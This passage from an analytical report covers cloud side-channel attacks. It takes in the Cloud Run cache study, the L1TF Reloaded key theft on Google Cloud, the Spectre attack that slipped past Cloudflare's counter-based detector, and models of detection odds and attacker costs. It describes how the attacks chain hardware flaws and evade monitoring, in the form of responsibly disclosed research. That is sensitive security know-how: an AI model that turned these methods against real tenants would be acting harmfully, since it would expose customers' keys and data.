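The Amazon paper that dismissed such attacks as impractical dates from 2022, before the Cloud Run study. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, makes a more specific case in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*. It says that customers' virtual machines never use the same core at the same time. On the cheaper machines that take turns on a core, the hypervisor clears out what the last customer left behind. AWS points out that most processor side-channel attacks have relied on sharing a core. Customers also never share pages of memory, which blocks an older and more precise attack called Flush+Reload.

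This protects well against those attacks, but the Cloud Run attack worked from a different core. AWS acknowledges that some sizes of virtual machine share a last-level cache, though it says they do not share cache lines simultaneously. That is little protection against Prime+Probe, which detects when one tenant's data has replaced another's. Customers can avoid the problem by renting a machine large enough to have a last-level cache to itself, or a dedicated server.

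Amazon still has a reasonable point, because Cloud Run and EC2 are different services. Zhao and colleagues say other clouds may be vulnerable to their techniques, but they didn't test any. Virtual machines on EC2 tend to run longer, which would give an attacker more time. But the attacker spread across Google's servers by exploiting Google's own scheduler, and would need a different method on EC2.

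AMD's first response, *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks* (2024), was shorter and noted that the study showed no impact on AMD products. This was true, since the researchers had attacked Intel processors, but it didn't mean that AMD's were safe. In February 2025, AMD published *Last-Level Cache Attack* in response to *ZenLeak*, a paper by Wuhan University researchers on using Prime+Probe against the last-level cache of AMD's Zen processors. This response describes the techniques as similar to the earlier ones and refers to the same advice, but doesn't repeat the claim of no impact. AMD's *Microarchitectural Cache Side-Channel Attacks* acknowledges another potential leak, reported by researchers at Microsoft's Azure.

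AMD advises programmers to use "constant-time" code, in which neither the memory a program reads nor the path it takes depends on a secret. The old OpenSSL code did the same amount of work for every digit, but it took a different path for a 0 than for a 1, so it failed the second condition. Constant-time code would have defeated this attack. Specialists can write encryption libraries this way, but it is much harder to do for a whole database or search engine, and cloud customers often can't tell whether the software they run is written this way.

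### Whether current software would leak

The Cloud Run study's largest gap is that it didn't test current encryption code. The researchers say they used the obsolete OpenSSL version only to illustrate their techniques. They showed that one tenant can follow another's cache use on a busy production cloud, closely enough to distinguish events a few microseconds apart. Whether that reveals a key depends on the victim's software. If a current library really is constant-time, the attacker would see the same pattern whatever the key was.

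Some customers do run old software. When İnci and colleagues scanned Amazon's South American region, 55% of the servers offering encrypted connections were using outdated libraries. That scan is about ten years old, so it is weak evidence of how many vulnerable servers are left. An attacker would also have to find one that signs messages on request and holds a key worth stealing.

The study also hasn't shown the whole attack working against a stranger. The researchers owned both accounts, and the 52 pairs already shared a server when timing began. A real attacker would have to search hundreds of servers for a victim that wasn't reporting its position, and find it before the victim's copies shut down. Each step looks feasible given the published results, but an attacker is less likely to complete all of them than any one.

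It is also unclear how well cache attacks work on secrets other than encryption keys. Most business software isn't constant-time, so its use of the cache may well depend on private data. But it may lack the regular timing that made the signature code easy to find, and an attacker who recovers only part of a customer record has no formula for calculating the rest. Transient execution attacks avoid this difficulty because they read memory directly.

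## An attack that read another virtual machine's memory on Google Cloud

*Rain*, a study by Hertogh and colleagues at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the University of Birmingham, is the strongest evidence that a published attack can work in a real cloud. The researchers stole a web server's private key from another VM on Google Cloud. Their victims ran the standard version of Nginx, a popular web server, on recent releases of Ubuntu and Debian. Unlike the Cloud Run attack, this one didn't depend on obsolete encryption code or on a victim that signed messages on request. The researchers didn't interact with the victim at all, according to WHY2025's *Spectre in the real world* (2025), a description of the conference talk that made the attack public.

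They call the attack L1TF Reloaded because it revives L1TF, an Intel flaw from January 2018 that most of the industry considered fixed.

### Two flaws that seemed harmless

The processor translates a memory address by looking it up in a table that gives the data's location. L1TF occurs when the table entry is marked invalid, so the access should fail, but the processor briefly uses any data the L1 cache holds from the location written in the entry.

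Customers control the tables inside their own VMs, so an attacker can write any location into an entry. The hypervisor's second translation normally confines the attacker to their own memory, but L1TF skips it. The attacker can therefore read any part of the server's memory that is in their core's L1 cache.

Newer Intel processors have a hardware fix. On older ones, the only complete software fix is to turn off the hardware that performs the second translation, which makes VMs much slower. Providers instead chose spot mitigations, which block the known ways to exploit a flaw but leave its root cause in place. They emptied the L1 cache at certain points before a VM resumed and stopped running two tenants on one core at once.

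This left a gap, because an Intel core can run two streams of instructions at once, on "hyperthreads" that share the L1 cache. When a tenant's VM requests a service from the hypervisor on one hyperthread, the hypervisor runs there while the tenant's code keeps running on the other. The tenant can then briefly read whatever the hypervisor brings into the cache. Microsoft (2018) warned about this in the month L1TF became public. Providers could close the gap by pausing the other hyperthread whenever the hypervisor runs, but that would slow the machine down a lot. Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit such a brief gap, and the hypervisor normally handles only harmless information about the attacker's own VM.

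A flaw called half-Spectre lets the attacker choose what data the hypervisor loads. Before a program looks up an item in a list, it usually checks that the list is long enough. An attacker can make many valid requests, which train the processor to predict that the check will succeed, and then request an item far beyond the end of the list. The processor fetches whatever is stored there before it finishes the check. In a full Spectre attack, a later instruction uses the fetched data in a way that reveals it. Half-Spectre code has no such instruction, so developers thought it was harmless and left much of it in place.

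The attack uses L1TF in place of the missing instruction. On one hyperthread, the attacker repeatedly asks the hypervisor for an item that doesn't exist, which brings the chosen memory into the L1 cache, and on the other, the attacker uses L1TF to read it. The rule against mixing tenants on a core helps the attacker, because it ensures that the attacker's two virtual processors run on the same core.

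In *Rain*, Hertogh and colleagues trace the combination to 2019, when Manthey and colleagues described it for the Xen hypervisor and Stecklina demonstrated it on Linux, using code inserted for the purpose. In 2020 Google tried to remove all the half-Spectre code it could find from KVM, the Linux hypervisor that both its cloud and Amazon's are based on. Hertogh and colleagues still found a usable piece after reading KVM's code for a few hours.

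### From a rented machine to a private key

An attacker first needs to know whether they are running on a vulnerable processor. The hypervisor can misreport the model, so the researchers measured how many past branches the branch predictor records. Intel's Skylake server chips and older ones record 93, while newer chips such as Ice Lake record 194. This test narrows the search but can't confirm that a processor is vulnerable, because Cascade Lake chips also record 93 but have the hardware fix. Further timing tests showed which defences each host used, and that both Google and Amazon had left the hyperthread gap open.

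Finding the key was the harder problem. The Google host had about 825 GB of memory and the attack read about one byte per second, so reading everything would have taken some 26,000 years. The researchers instead followed the records that an operating system keeps to find its own data. The table shows the average time each stage took in the successful runs.

| Stage | Average time | Share of total |
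|---|---|---|
| Locate the hypervisor's list in memory | 10.9 hours | 76.3% |
| Find the victim's VM on the host | 2.6 hours | 18.3% |
| Find the web server inside that VM | 0.3 hours | 2.2% |
| Read the private key | 0.4 hours | 3.2% |

The first stage takes so long because the two flaws use different kinds of address. Half-Spectre fetches data at a chosen distance from the start of the hypervisor's list, but L1TF needs the data's physical location. The attacker must find where the list begins in physical memory. Their program keeps making the hypervisor load the start of the list while it tries one page of memory after another until it finds the expected pattern. It checks only two bytes per page to save time. The search took between half an hour and three days, depending on luck.

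On a mostly idle machine, the hypervisor also skipped the vulnerable code about 99.9% of the time. So for the long search, the researchers used another piece of KVM code, which reliably loads the start of the same list but can't be made to read past its end.

Once they knew the list's location, they could read any memory on the host. They started with the hypervisor's record of their own VM and followed stored addresses from record to record until they reached the list of programs running on the host. Each VM appears there as a program, often with a recognizable name. They used the victim's entry to find the tables that translate the victim's addresses. The attacker's program could then do both translations itself and read the memory inside the victim's VM.

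There it found another list of running programs, which included Nginx. Nginx keeps its private key in a predictable place. The key consists mainly of two secret prime numbers of 128 bytes each. Only about one in 710 numbers of that size is prime, so a number with a misread byte would almost certainly fail a primality test, and the program would then read it again.

Errors earlier in the chain mattered more, because a single wrong address would lead the program to read meaningless data. At one second per byte, the program read about 95% of bytes correctly on standard Linux and on Amazon, but only about half on Google. Google told the researchers that the difference came from a defence it has not made public. If each byte had an independent 50% chance of being right, the program would read an eight-byte address correctly once in 256 attempts on average.

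Repeating every measurement would have taken too long. *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the running time would grow with the square of the chain's length. The researchers instead checked every few steps that they had reached the kind of record they expected, and went back if they hadn't. For example, many Linux lists link each entry to the one before it as well as the one after, so after moving forward, the program could check that the new entry pointed back to the old one. Google's extra defence may have slowed the attack, but it didn't stop it.

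### How reliably the attack worked

The researchers ran the complete attack 28 times on six Google hosts. In 25 runs it recovered the whole key without an error, taking 14.2 hours on average. The time varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.2 hours, mainly because the first stage depends so much on luck. The other three runs failed in that stage.

These hosts were mostly idle, so the researchers repeated the test with as much disturbance as they could create. They added three large VMs to a host. One constantly overwrote the shared cache, another copied hundreds of gigabytes of files, and the third downloaded huge files from the internet. An outside computer also sent the victim's web server 100 requests per second. The attack succeeded in all ten runs, taking 15.2 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 9.9 hours. The average was an hour longer than in the earlier test, which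 is well within the normal variation between runs.

L1TF Reloaded probably resists noise better than Prime+Probe on the last-level cache because the secret passes through the L1 cache of the attacker's own core, which other virtual machines aren't using.

Google and Amazon each reproduced the attack on their own cloud, using the researchers' code.

A website's private key suits this attack because it is small and lets whoever holds it impersonate the site. The same method could read anything else in the victim's memory, but a megabyte would take more than eleven days. A thief could therefore steal keys and passwords this way, but not a large customer database.

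### Why customers' data didn't leak on Amazon

The researchers also rented a C5 host on Amazon, where they read the hypervisor's memory more accurately than on Google and found the records of two victim VMs. They couldn't read the VMs' contents, because Amazon uses a defence called memory unmapping. It leaves the hypervisor with no addresses for customers' memory, so an attacker can't make the hypervisor fetch that data.

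Amazon's customers had this protection before the researchers built their attack. In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi says that customers' data on Amazon's current system, Nitro, is not at risk. Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the company credits Nitro's design as well as patches. AWS says it generally designs against whole classes of weakness, even those that nobody yet knows how to exploit, and in this case the policy worked. Amazon sponsored some of the research, but so did Google, whose customers' data did leak.

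The researchers told Amazon that the attack weakened its system's security but did not put customer data at direct risk. The leaked host data was not sensitive in itself, but it could help an attacker exploit an ordinary software bug, for example by revealing where the hypervisor's code is in memory.

The researchers also didn't check every place where customer data might remain within reach, such as the buffers that hold data on its way to or from a disk or network. Data hidden in one place can still be exposed in another. One record, which held only information about a victim's VM, was missing from the main map of memory, but they eventually read it through another part of the hypervisor's address space. They asked Amazon to publish exactly what it hides, because its customers' security depends on those details.

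### What the tests left out

For safety, the researchers attacked only their own VMs, on hosts that Google and Amazon had reserved for them. Both companies confirmed that shared hosts use the same hardware and software as the reserved ones and differ only in how the provider assigns VMs to them. Reading a victim's memory should therefore work equally well on a shared host, but the study didn't test how an attacker would get onto the same host as a chosen victim.

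This matters less to an attacker who has no particular victim in mind. The disclosure report describes an attacker who rents VMs, finds out who else is on the host, and steals what looks useful. Someone targeting a particular company would first have to get a VM on the same host as one of that company's. The experiments on Cloud Run and Azure Functions suggest that this may be possible, but those services run short-lived programs, and Google may assign ordinary VMs to hosts differently.

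A shared host may also run more VMs than the test machines did. The reserved Google machines had 96 virtual processors, enough for 48 VMs of the size the researchers attacked, but even the noisy test had only five. Finding one particular victim among dozens would presumably take longer than 2.6 hours. The attacker's and victim's VMs would both have to stay on the host until the attack finished.

The restriction to older Intel processors is more important. Intel's server chips are vulnerable up to the Skylake generation, and the researchers couldn't find out how many of these the providers still use. As a rough substitute, they counted the machine types that customers can rent. Of Amazon's 10 general-purpose Intel types, 4 may run on vulnerable chips, as may 4 of Google's 20. These fractions don't measure the share of customers exposed, since some types are much more popular than others.

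An attacker can choose a machine type that is likely to be vulnerable to L1TF. Every processor listed for Google's N1 type had the flaw, and the researchers easily got a vulnerable C5 machine on Amazon, although some C5 machines have newer chips. But the victim must share the attacker's older hardware, so the danger from L1TF shrinks as providers replace that hardware.

Hertogh and colleagues argue that their success makes attacks through newer flaws more believable. They name two groups of Intel flaws, from 2019 and 2023, and AMD's TSA flaws, all of which can leak data within a core. Many of the techniques would also work with these flaws. But each flaw has its own fixes, and the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could get around those fixes in a cloud.

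The attack also took a lot of manual work. Neither company told the researchers which version of Linux its hosts ran or what changes it had made, so they leaked some of the hypervisor's records and compared them with the same records on their own Linux machine to work out where each piece of information was stored. Some items were thousands of bytes away from where standard Linux keeps them, and Linux deliberately shuffles the contents of certain records.

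The layout was the same on different hosts within each cloud, so the researchers had to do this only once per provider. They are fairly sure that software could do it. A criminal group would do most of the work before its first theft, and could then attack many hosts until the provider changed its software. Slow and unreliable leakage, a common reason for doubting these attacks, now looks like a weak one, at least for small secrets. The need for rare expertise is still a serious obstacle, since a specialist research group took months to develop this attack.

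### Disclosure, bounty and fixes

The researchers reported the attack to Google and Amazon on 7 May 2025 and later told Intel, the Linux developers and other cloud providers. They made it public on 11 August at WHY2025, a hacker conference in the Netherlands. They presented it anonymously because the paper was still under review.

Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during several months of development and testing. Both companies knew in advance which machines the researchers would use and when. Google had been monitoring its cloud for certain kinds of L1TF attack since 2018.

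Google agreed that L1TF Reloaded directly threatened its customers and paid the researchers $151,515. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $150,000 for L1TF Exploit Leaking Data From Public Cloud*, this was the top reward in Google's cloud bug-bounty programme, and Google had never paid it before. The company had been much less receptive to the Cloud Run findings. Google also supported the L1TF Reloaded project from early on. Paganini (2025), in *$150K awarded for L1TF Reloaded exploit that bypasses cloud mitigations*, quotes Google's account of how the Amsterdam group invited Google staff to discuss research ideas and later proposed the study, for which Google supplied a reserved host.

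The researchers wrote a small patch that stops the processor from running ahead with an out-of-range request at the point they had exploited. Linux adopted the patch, and both companies installed it. It is another spot mitigation, and the researchers warn that developers keep adding similarly vulnerable code to important software. On its vulnerable processors, Google also introduced address space isolation, which keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's reach most of the time.

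Google Cloud rated the problem as high severity in its bulletin and told customers that they didn't need to do anything. It listed the attack under L1TF's official vulnerability number from 2018, so public records could list a theft by this method as the use of a seven-year-old flaw. Google said that nobody had found or reported any evidence of exploitation of two new Intel flaws that it announced the next day, but it made no such statement about L1TF Reloaded.

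## Whether an attack would be noticed

The lack of known thefts is reassuring only to the extent that attacks leave traces somebody would recognise. Such thefts may often go unnoticed, since neither Google's nor Amazon's monitoring detected L1TF Reloaded during months of testing.

### What an attack leaves behind

Most break-ins leave evidence on the victim's machine, such as an unfamiliar login, a strange program or a crash, but side-channel attacks usually don't. In Prime+Probe, attackers only read their own data and time those reads, which any customer is allowed to do. A transient execution attack fetches somebody else's data, but the processor discards the instructions that fetched it, so the operating system has no forbidden access to log. *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (Kosasih, 2023) notes that cache attacks leave traces only in the processor's internal state, which makes them harder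 to detect than ordinary malware.

The simplest version of Meltdown was an exception because it repeatedly attempted forbidden reads, each causing a memory error that the operating system could count. Trend Micro's *Detecting Attacks that Exploit Meltdown and Spectre with Performance Counters* reports that an alarm for programs with too many of these errors caught the attack and rarely flagged anything else. But attackers could avoid the errors by using a processor feature that cancels a group of operations when one fails, without notifying the operating system.

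That leaves defenders with the processor's performance counters, which chip makers added to help programmers find faults. The counters track events such as cache misses and wrong branch predictions. A cache attack tends to cause an unusual number of misses, and a Spectre attack runs the same few branches over and over. A modern Intel core can count only about seven of the hundreds of available events at once, according to a 2019 survey by Das, Werner and colleagues, *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*. The totals may suggest that a program is behaving oddly, but they don't show whether it read a secret or whose secret it was.

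### How Cloudflare's detector missed an attack

Cloudflare put a counter-based detector into service on Workers, where thousands of tenants share a process. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues, 2021) had shown that Spectre could leak one tenant's data to another there, at an estimated rate of about 120 bits per hour. The estimate came from a local copy of the system and assumed that every read succeeded. At the time, Cloudflare stopped scripts after 50 milliseconds, which was too short for the attack, but it was considering longer limits, so the researchers designed a defence.

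Their detector compares the number of branches a script runs with the number of times the processor looks up where the script's code sits in memory. A Spectre attack repeats a short piece of code, so it runs many branches for each lookup. *Flush+Flush* (2015) had used lookups in the same way to make cache attacks stand out. The researchers set the threshold at 4,096 branches per lookup. A script that exceeds it keeps running, but the system moves it into its own process, away from other tenants' secrets.

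In one load test, giving every script its own process made light scripts use eight times as much processor time. The detector slowed the system by only 2% and flagged 0.61% of ordinary scripts. These false alarms did little harm because the scripts kept running. The detector caught the researchers' own attack and 13 published Spectre examples. The researchers couldn't measure how many real attacks it missed, because they assumed that nobody was attacking the live service.

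Schwarzl later joined Cloudflare, and in 2024 and early 2025 he tested the defence again with colleagues there and at the University of Edinburgh. They published the results in August 2026. Workers can run on any of Cloudflare's servers, so the attacker's script usually only had to send a request to the victim's web address for the system to start the victim's script in the same process.

Measuring time was harder because the script's own clock was frozen, so it had to get timestamps from another computer over an open network connection. Finding data in the cache saves only a few nanoseconds, but those timestamps could be off by microseconds to milliseconds. The researchers therefore followed each secret read with a long series of memory accesses that ran quickly or slowly depending on the secret bit. In the 2026 paper, Schwarzl and colleagues report that this widened the timing difference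 to a median of 1.17 milliseconds.

At its top speed of 12 bits per second, the attack read about 99% of bits correctly. A 300-character login token has 2,400 bits. Once the attacker had found it in memory, reading it would take 200 seconds at that speed, compared with 20 hours at the 2021 rate. About 20 bits would be wrong, so the attacker would have to repeat some readings.

The researchers ran the main tests at night, when the server's processors were 10% to 25% busy, which is close to ideal for an attacker. The attack was slower at busier times. But Schwarzl and Pedersen point out that a real attacker could also pick a quiet server by choosing a data centre where it is night.

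The detector missed the attack partly because it isolated a script only after the script had finished. The researchers used a Cloudflare feature for long-lived connections to keep theirs running for five to more than 20 hours. Their script's constant requests for the time also ran a lot of networking code, which added lookups and so lowered the ratio the detector checked, branches per lookup. In a hypothetical case, a script with 8 million branches and 1,000 lookups has 8,000 branches per lookup, well over the threshold. If network traffic adds 3,000 lookups and few branches, the ratio falls to about 2,000 and the script looks ordinary.

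The Hacker News noticed that Cloudflare's announcement attributes these weaknesses to a limitation in how the company had built the detector, while the paper calls both fundamental to the approach. Waiting for a script to finish looks like a fixable mistake, since a detector can check scripts while they run. The ratio is a more fundamental problem because attackers control how much network traffic their scripts produce.

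### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare says its detector now accounts for scripts that run for a long time or use the network heavily. The company is also investigating whether to treat timestamp requests as a warning sign. An attacker who reads a secret bit by bit must repeatedly request the time before and after bursts of computation, and the researchers found that this leaves a recognisable pattern.

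The company also made the attack harder by adopting a sandbox for the JavaScript engine. The sandbox replaces most full memory addresses with short offsets, which can't point outside a tenant's own area. The researchers confirmed in local tests that this blocks the code they had used. But some data still uses full addresses, and other variants of Spectre might work.

In September 2025 Cloudflare added memory protection keys, a processor feature that labels each tenant's memory with one of about 12 keys and blocks access with the wrong key. If the system assigns keys at random, an attacker's key will differ from the victim's about 92% of the time. According to Corry and Gupta's *Safe in the sandbox*, Cloudflare also rotates the keys so that no two sandboxes within 32 gigabytes of each other share one.

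Corry and Gupta say that when an attack through an ordinary software bug reads memory with the wrong key, the script is killed and Cloudflare's staff are notified. Such an alert would be much better evidence than a shift in a counter. But the keys may well block a Spectre read without triggering an alert, because processors don't normally report errors caused by instructions they later discard.

The detector would have missed this attack, so it can't have contributed much to Cloudflare's finding of no exploitation over three years. If Cloudflare kept detailed records of connections and running times, its staff could have searched them for scripts that ran for hours and constantly requested the time. Cloudflare didn't explain in its announcement what they searched. The finding makes heavy use of this attack less likely, but it is only weak evidence against brief use or the use of a different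 method.

### Detectors in the laboratory

Cloudflare's experience fits a longer record of detectors that work well until someone tests them under harder conditions. Das and colleagues studied 56 papers from various fields that used performance counters, and another 41 on security. In fields such as performance analysis, more than 45% of the papers advised against relying on counters, often because the same program can produce different counts from run to run. Only four of the 41 security papers mentioned this problem, yet security tools often look for small differences, and a variation of 1% to 5% can cause errors.

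Kosasih reviewed 48 papers that proposed counter-based detectors for cache attacks. Only eight tested their detector against an attacker who tried to avoid it. He also requested the detectors' code and ended up with just two that worked. In his tests, one missed 13.9% of attacks. The other missed 15.7% and also flagged half of the harmless programs.

Kosasih then built his own detector, which correctly classified 1,000 runs of attacks and 1,000 runs of harmless programs. It failed when he hid an attack inside the activity of a harmless program. It also needed time to collect enough data. When it took readings every 10 milliseconds instead of every 100, it missed 43% of the attacks it had previously caught. In *SoK*, Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied hidden attacks further and found no statistically significant change in the counters. They concluded this kind of detection was not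 ready for real-world use.

Newer work suggests the same. In *Characterizing the Variance Envelope*, Kotha (2026) trained a detector on an idle Intel computer and scored it with F1, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Where Kotha tested the detector | F1 score |
|---|---|
| The same computer, idle | 1.00 |
| A newer Intel computer, idle | 0.99 |
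| The first computer, with other programs using its memory heavily | 0.54 |
| An Arm processor, with an attack that paused between reads | 0.00 |

A cloud server resembles the busy computer more than the idle one. The zero is harder to interpret, because Kotha changed the processor and the attack at the same time. The detector was also deliberately simple, judging each reading separately, and the computers were small, older machines rather than cloud servers. A better detector might do well in some of these conditions. Under heavy memory use in Kotha's tests, branch counts still distinguished a Prime+Probe version of Spectre from harmless programs, but counts of L1 cache misses no longer did. When that attack slowed down, both signals became hard to separate from background activity, so an attacker who is willing to wait can stay hidden by working more slowly.

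### A thousand false alarms a day

Even if a detector catches most attacks, staff may not find them among the false alarms. Suppose a provider monitors a million machines, and the detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them each day, which is 1,000 false alarms. If ten machines are under attack and the detector catches nine, staff have 1,009 alarms to investigate, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. At an hour per alarm, that would take about 126 people working eight-hour days. These numbers are illustrative, but any large cloud faces the same difficulty.

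A detector that raises no false alarms in the laboratory could still raise many in a large cloud. Kosasih's detector raised none in 1,000 harmless runs, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of achieving the same result. If it wrongly flagged 0.3% of a million machines each day, it would raise 3,000 false alarms a day.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. In the 2021 study, Schwarzl and colleagues found that a threshold of 1,024 branches per lookup flagged 21.41% of ordinary scripts, while one of 65,536 flagged none. But a published JavaScript attack averaged about 19,000 branches per lookup in their tests, so the higher threshold would have missed it.

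Cloudflare can tolerate false alarms because its system responds automatically. The response protects customers but doesn't show whether a flagged script was an attack, so a provider could stop a real attack and never know it.

### What silence can show

The value of the silence depends on how often an attack would become public. Let *d* be the chance that somebody discovers a given campaign and publishes the discovery. A campaign here means one attacker's sustained use of side channels against cloud tenants, whether against one victim or many. If there have been *n* campaigns and each has the same independent chance of becoming public, then

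probability of hearing about none = (1 − *d*)ⁿ

The table shows the largest number of campaigns for which that probability is at least 5%. If there had been more campaigns, it would be surprising to see no reports at all.

| Chance that a campaign becomes public | Most campaigns compatible with silence |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,994 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 30% | 8 |

Nobody has measured *d*, so these values are illustrative. The right-hand column gives upper limits rather than estimates, because an absence of reports is always compatible with there having been no campaigns.

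The formula can also show how far silence should change someone's mind. Suppose someone thinks 0 and 20 campaigns are equally likely. If *d* is 1%, there is an 82% chance of hearing nothing about 20 campaigns, so silence should lower this person's belief in them only from 50% to 45%. If *d* is 30%, silence should lower it to less than 0.1%.

Assuming independence makes silence look more informative than it is. If one campaign escapes notice because nobody knows how to detect its method, others using the same method probably will too. Suppose *d* is equally likely to be 1% for every campaign or 30% for every campaign. The limit is then 229, much closer to the 298 for a *d* of 1% than to the limit for a *d* of 30%. If there had been many campaigns and *d* were 30%, at least one would almost certainly have become public, so continued silence mainly suggests that *d* is low.

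### How likely a campaign is to come to light

*d* may well be low, because somebody has to notice that something is wrong, trace it to a side channel, and make it public. If the chances of those steps were 20%, 25% and 50%, *d* would be only 2.5%, and a lack of public reports would be compatible with up to 118 campaigns.

Tracing the theft may be the hardest step, because someone who uses a stolen login token looks like the customer it belongs to. Investigators would first suspect a stolen password or an infected laptop. By the time they considered a side channel, the attacker may have deleted the rented machine, and the data in its cache will be gone. A provider that worked out what had happened might prefer to fix the problem quietly.

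The case for a higher value is that attacks can also be discovered without monitoring. The attacker needs software, accounts and somewhere to store stolen data, and any of these can expose them. The CANVAS exploit, for example, became public when someone uploaded it to VirusTotal. Police who seize a criminal group's server might find the attack program alongside the stolen keys, or a member of the group might tell someone about the attack.

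The thefts could also attract attention. Investigators may never find out how a single company lost a private key. But if ten companies lose keys that they kept only on their servers, and none finds a sign of a break-in, someone may notice that all ten used the same type of cloud machine.

The longer a campaign runs, the more likely it is to be exposed. If a campaign had a 5% chance of exposure each year from leaks, arrests or suspicious thefts, the chance over eight years would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. That would put *d* above the highest value in the table, even without detection by performance counters. But the 34% would apply only to campaigns that began soon after Spectre became public. One that started a year ago would have had only a 5% chance.

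The value of *d* probably also differs a lot between attackers. Criminals usually have to use or sell what they steal, and they make more money by robbing many victims, which gives them more chances to be caught. An intelligence service may want one key from one target, and can keep both the key and the method to itself. Nearly nine years without a confirmed case is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals haven't been doing this on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that no intelligence service has ever done it.

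## What a side-channel attack costs compared with easier ways in

An attacker who can read the memory of another customer on the same server might still prefer an easier method. An employee may give away the same secret over the phone, or an unpatched web application may expose it. Side-channel thefts could therefore be rare even if the attacks work well and would go unnoticed.

### The attacker's choice

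Let *V* be what the secret is worth to the attacker, *p* the chance that a method obtains it, and *C* what the method costs. The expected gain is *pV* − *C*. A side channel makes sense only if this gain is positive and larger than the gain from every alternative. Writing *s* for the side channel and *a* for an alternative, the second condition is

(*p*ₛ − *p*ₐ)*V* > *C*ₛ − *C*ₐ

If a side-channel attack costs more than another way in and is no likelier to succeed, the other way is better however much the secret is worth. Suppose a side channel costs $350,000 more than phishing (tricking staff into giving access) and has a 25% chance of success. If phishing has a 5% chance, the side channel is the better choice only when the secret is worth more than $1.75 million. That threshold rises to $35 million if phishing has a 24% chance.

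Attackers have to research the side channel, rent machines, find the victim and risk exposure. They do the research once and can reuse it against many victims, but the other three recur. The expected loss from exposure is the chance of getting caught times the loss that would follow. A criminal might go to prison. A provider that discovered the attack would try to block it for every customer, so an intelligence service might lose the method.

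### What L1TF Reloaded would have cost

L1TF Reloaded, the attack that stole a key from another VM on Google's cloud, took an average of 13.5 hours to find the victim's VM on a host. Hertogh and colleagues ran it from a small VM with two virtual processors and 7.5 GB of memory. Assume that such a machine costs $0.10 an hour and that the attacker examines 1,000 vulnerable hosts once each. The rental comes to

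13.5 hours × 1,000 hosts × $0.10 per hour = $1,350

With 100 VMs, each examining ten hosts in turn, the search would take just under six days. Stealing a key from a chosen victim would then take another 0.7 hours and cost about 7 cents. A single run can be very slow, but the total for 1,000 hosts is fairly predictable. Its standard deviation is only about 4% if the runs are independent and vary as much as they did in the researchers' tests.

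Some of these assumptions favour the attacker. The table shows what happens when they change one at a time.

| Assumption | Machine hours | Rental |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hosts, each examined once | 13,500 | $1,350 |
| Finding the victim's VM takes ten times as long because the hosts are crowded | 36,900 | $3,690 |
| VMs land on the 1,000 hosts at random, and the attacker launches 3,000 to reach 95% of them | 40,500 | $4,050 |
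| 100,000 hosts, each examined once | 1,350,000 | $135,000 |

Rental is cheap in the first three cases, and a well-funded group could afford the fourth. Labour costs much more. If three specialists worked for six months at $250,000 a year each, including overheads, the research would cost $375,000, nearly 280 times the rental in the first row. Spread over 100 victims, that would be $3,750 each. The same specialists could instead have legally collected Google's $151,515 bounty.

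The shortage of vulnerable hosts may be a bigger obstacle than either. Google and Amazon have blocked L1TF Reloaded, so the example shows what the attack would have required before the fixes. The researchers' code is public, but a thief would now have to adapt it to another flaw, or find a provider that runs old Intel processors and hasn't applied the fixes. Anyone who starts from scratch also risks losing months of work to a single patch.

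### How attackers get into clouds

Three reports on real break-ins suggest that ordinary methods often succeed. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* covers intrusions into its customers' systems in the second half of 2025. *M-Trends 2026* covers cloud break-ins investigated during 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on more than 22,000 breaches, not all of them in clouds. The table gives the share of cases that began with each method, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

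| First way in | Google's cloud customers | Mandiant's cloud cases | Breaches of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 44.5% | 6% | 31% |
| Stolen, weak or missing credentials | 27.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Phishing by phone or email | – | 38% | 16% |
| Misconfiguration | 21.0% | – | – |
| Compromise of a supplier or partner | – | 17% | – |
| Insiders | – | 14% | – |

The first two columns differ on software flaws, probably because they count different events. Google's figures include attackers who plant cryptocurrency miners on unpatched machines. Companies presumably call in Mandiant for more serious intrusions, which more often began with a phone call or a stolen login. Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) reports that whenever attackers got past the edge of a cloud environment, they used valid accounts and abused credentials.

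None of these sources lists side channels as a way in. That is weak evidence that nobody used one, but the figures show that other methods of attack work.

Organisations also take a long time to fix software flaws. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, and that the median time to a full fix was 43 days. When a serious flaw in React, a popular web framework, became public in December 2025, Google Cloud saw attackers using it within about 48 hours.

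A thief can reach many customers at once without sharing hardware with any of them. In 2025 one group stole access tokens linked to Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the sales software Salesforce, and used them to copy data in bulk from Drift customers' accounts. Other criminals paid contractors to export browser records containing session cookies, which can let a thief take over someone's login. The Spectre attack on Cloudflare was a much slower way to get the same kind of secret.

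Attackers may change methods when one gets harder. In the first half of 2025, weak or missing credentials accounted for 47.1% of intrusions into Google's cloud customers and software flaws for only 2.9%. The credential share later fell to about 27%, and Google suggests that its stronger credential protections pushed attackers towards software flaws. The shares alone don't prove this, because the credential share would have fallen just as far if the number of credential attacks had stayed the same while total intrusions rose by 73%. But if Google is right, attackers who lost one easy method switched to another easy method rather than to side-channel attacks on the processor.

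### Software bugs that cross between tenants

An attacker who wants another tenant's data can also look for an ordinary bug in the provider's software. ChaosDB, which the security company Wiz disclosed in 2021, was a flaw in Microsoft's Cosmos DB database service. A customer could use the service's built-in notebook feature to get the keys to other customers' databases. With those keys, the customer could change the databases' contents, or read them far faster than a side channel could leak memory a byte at a time.

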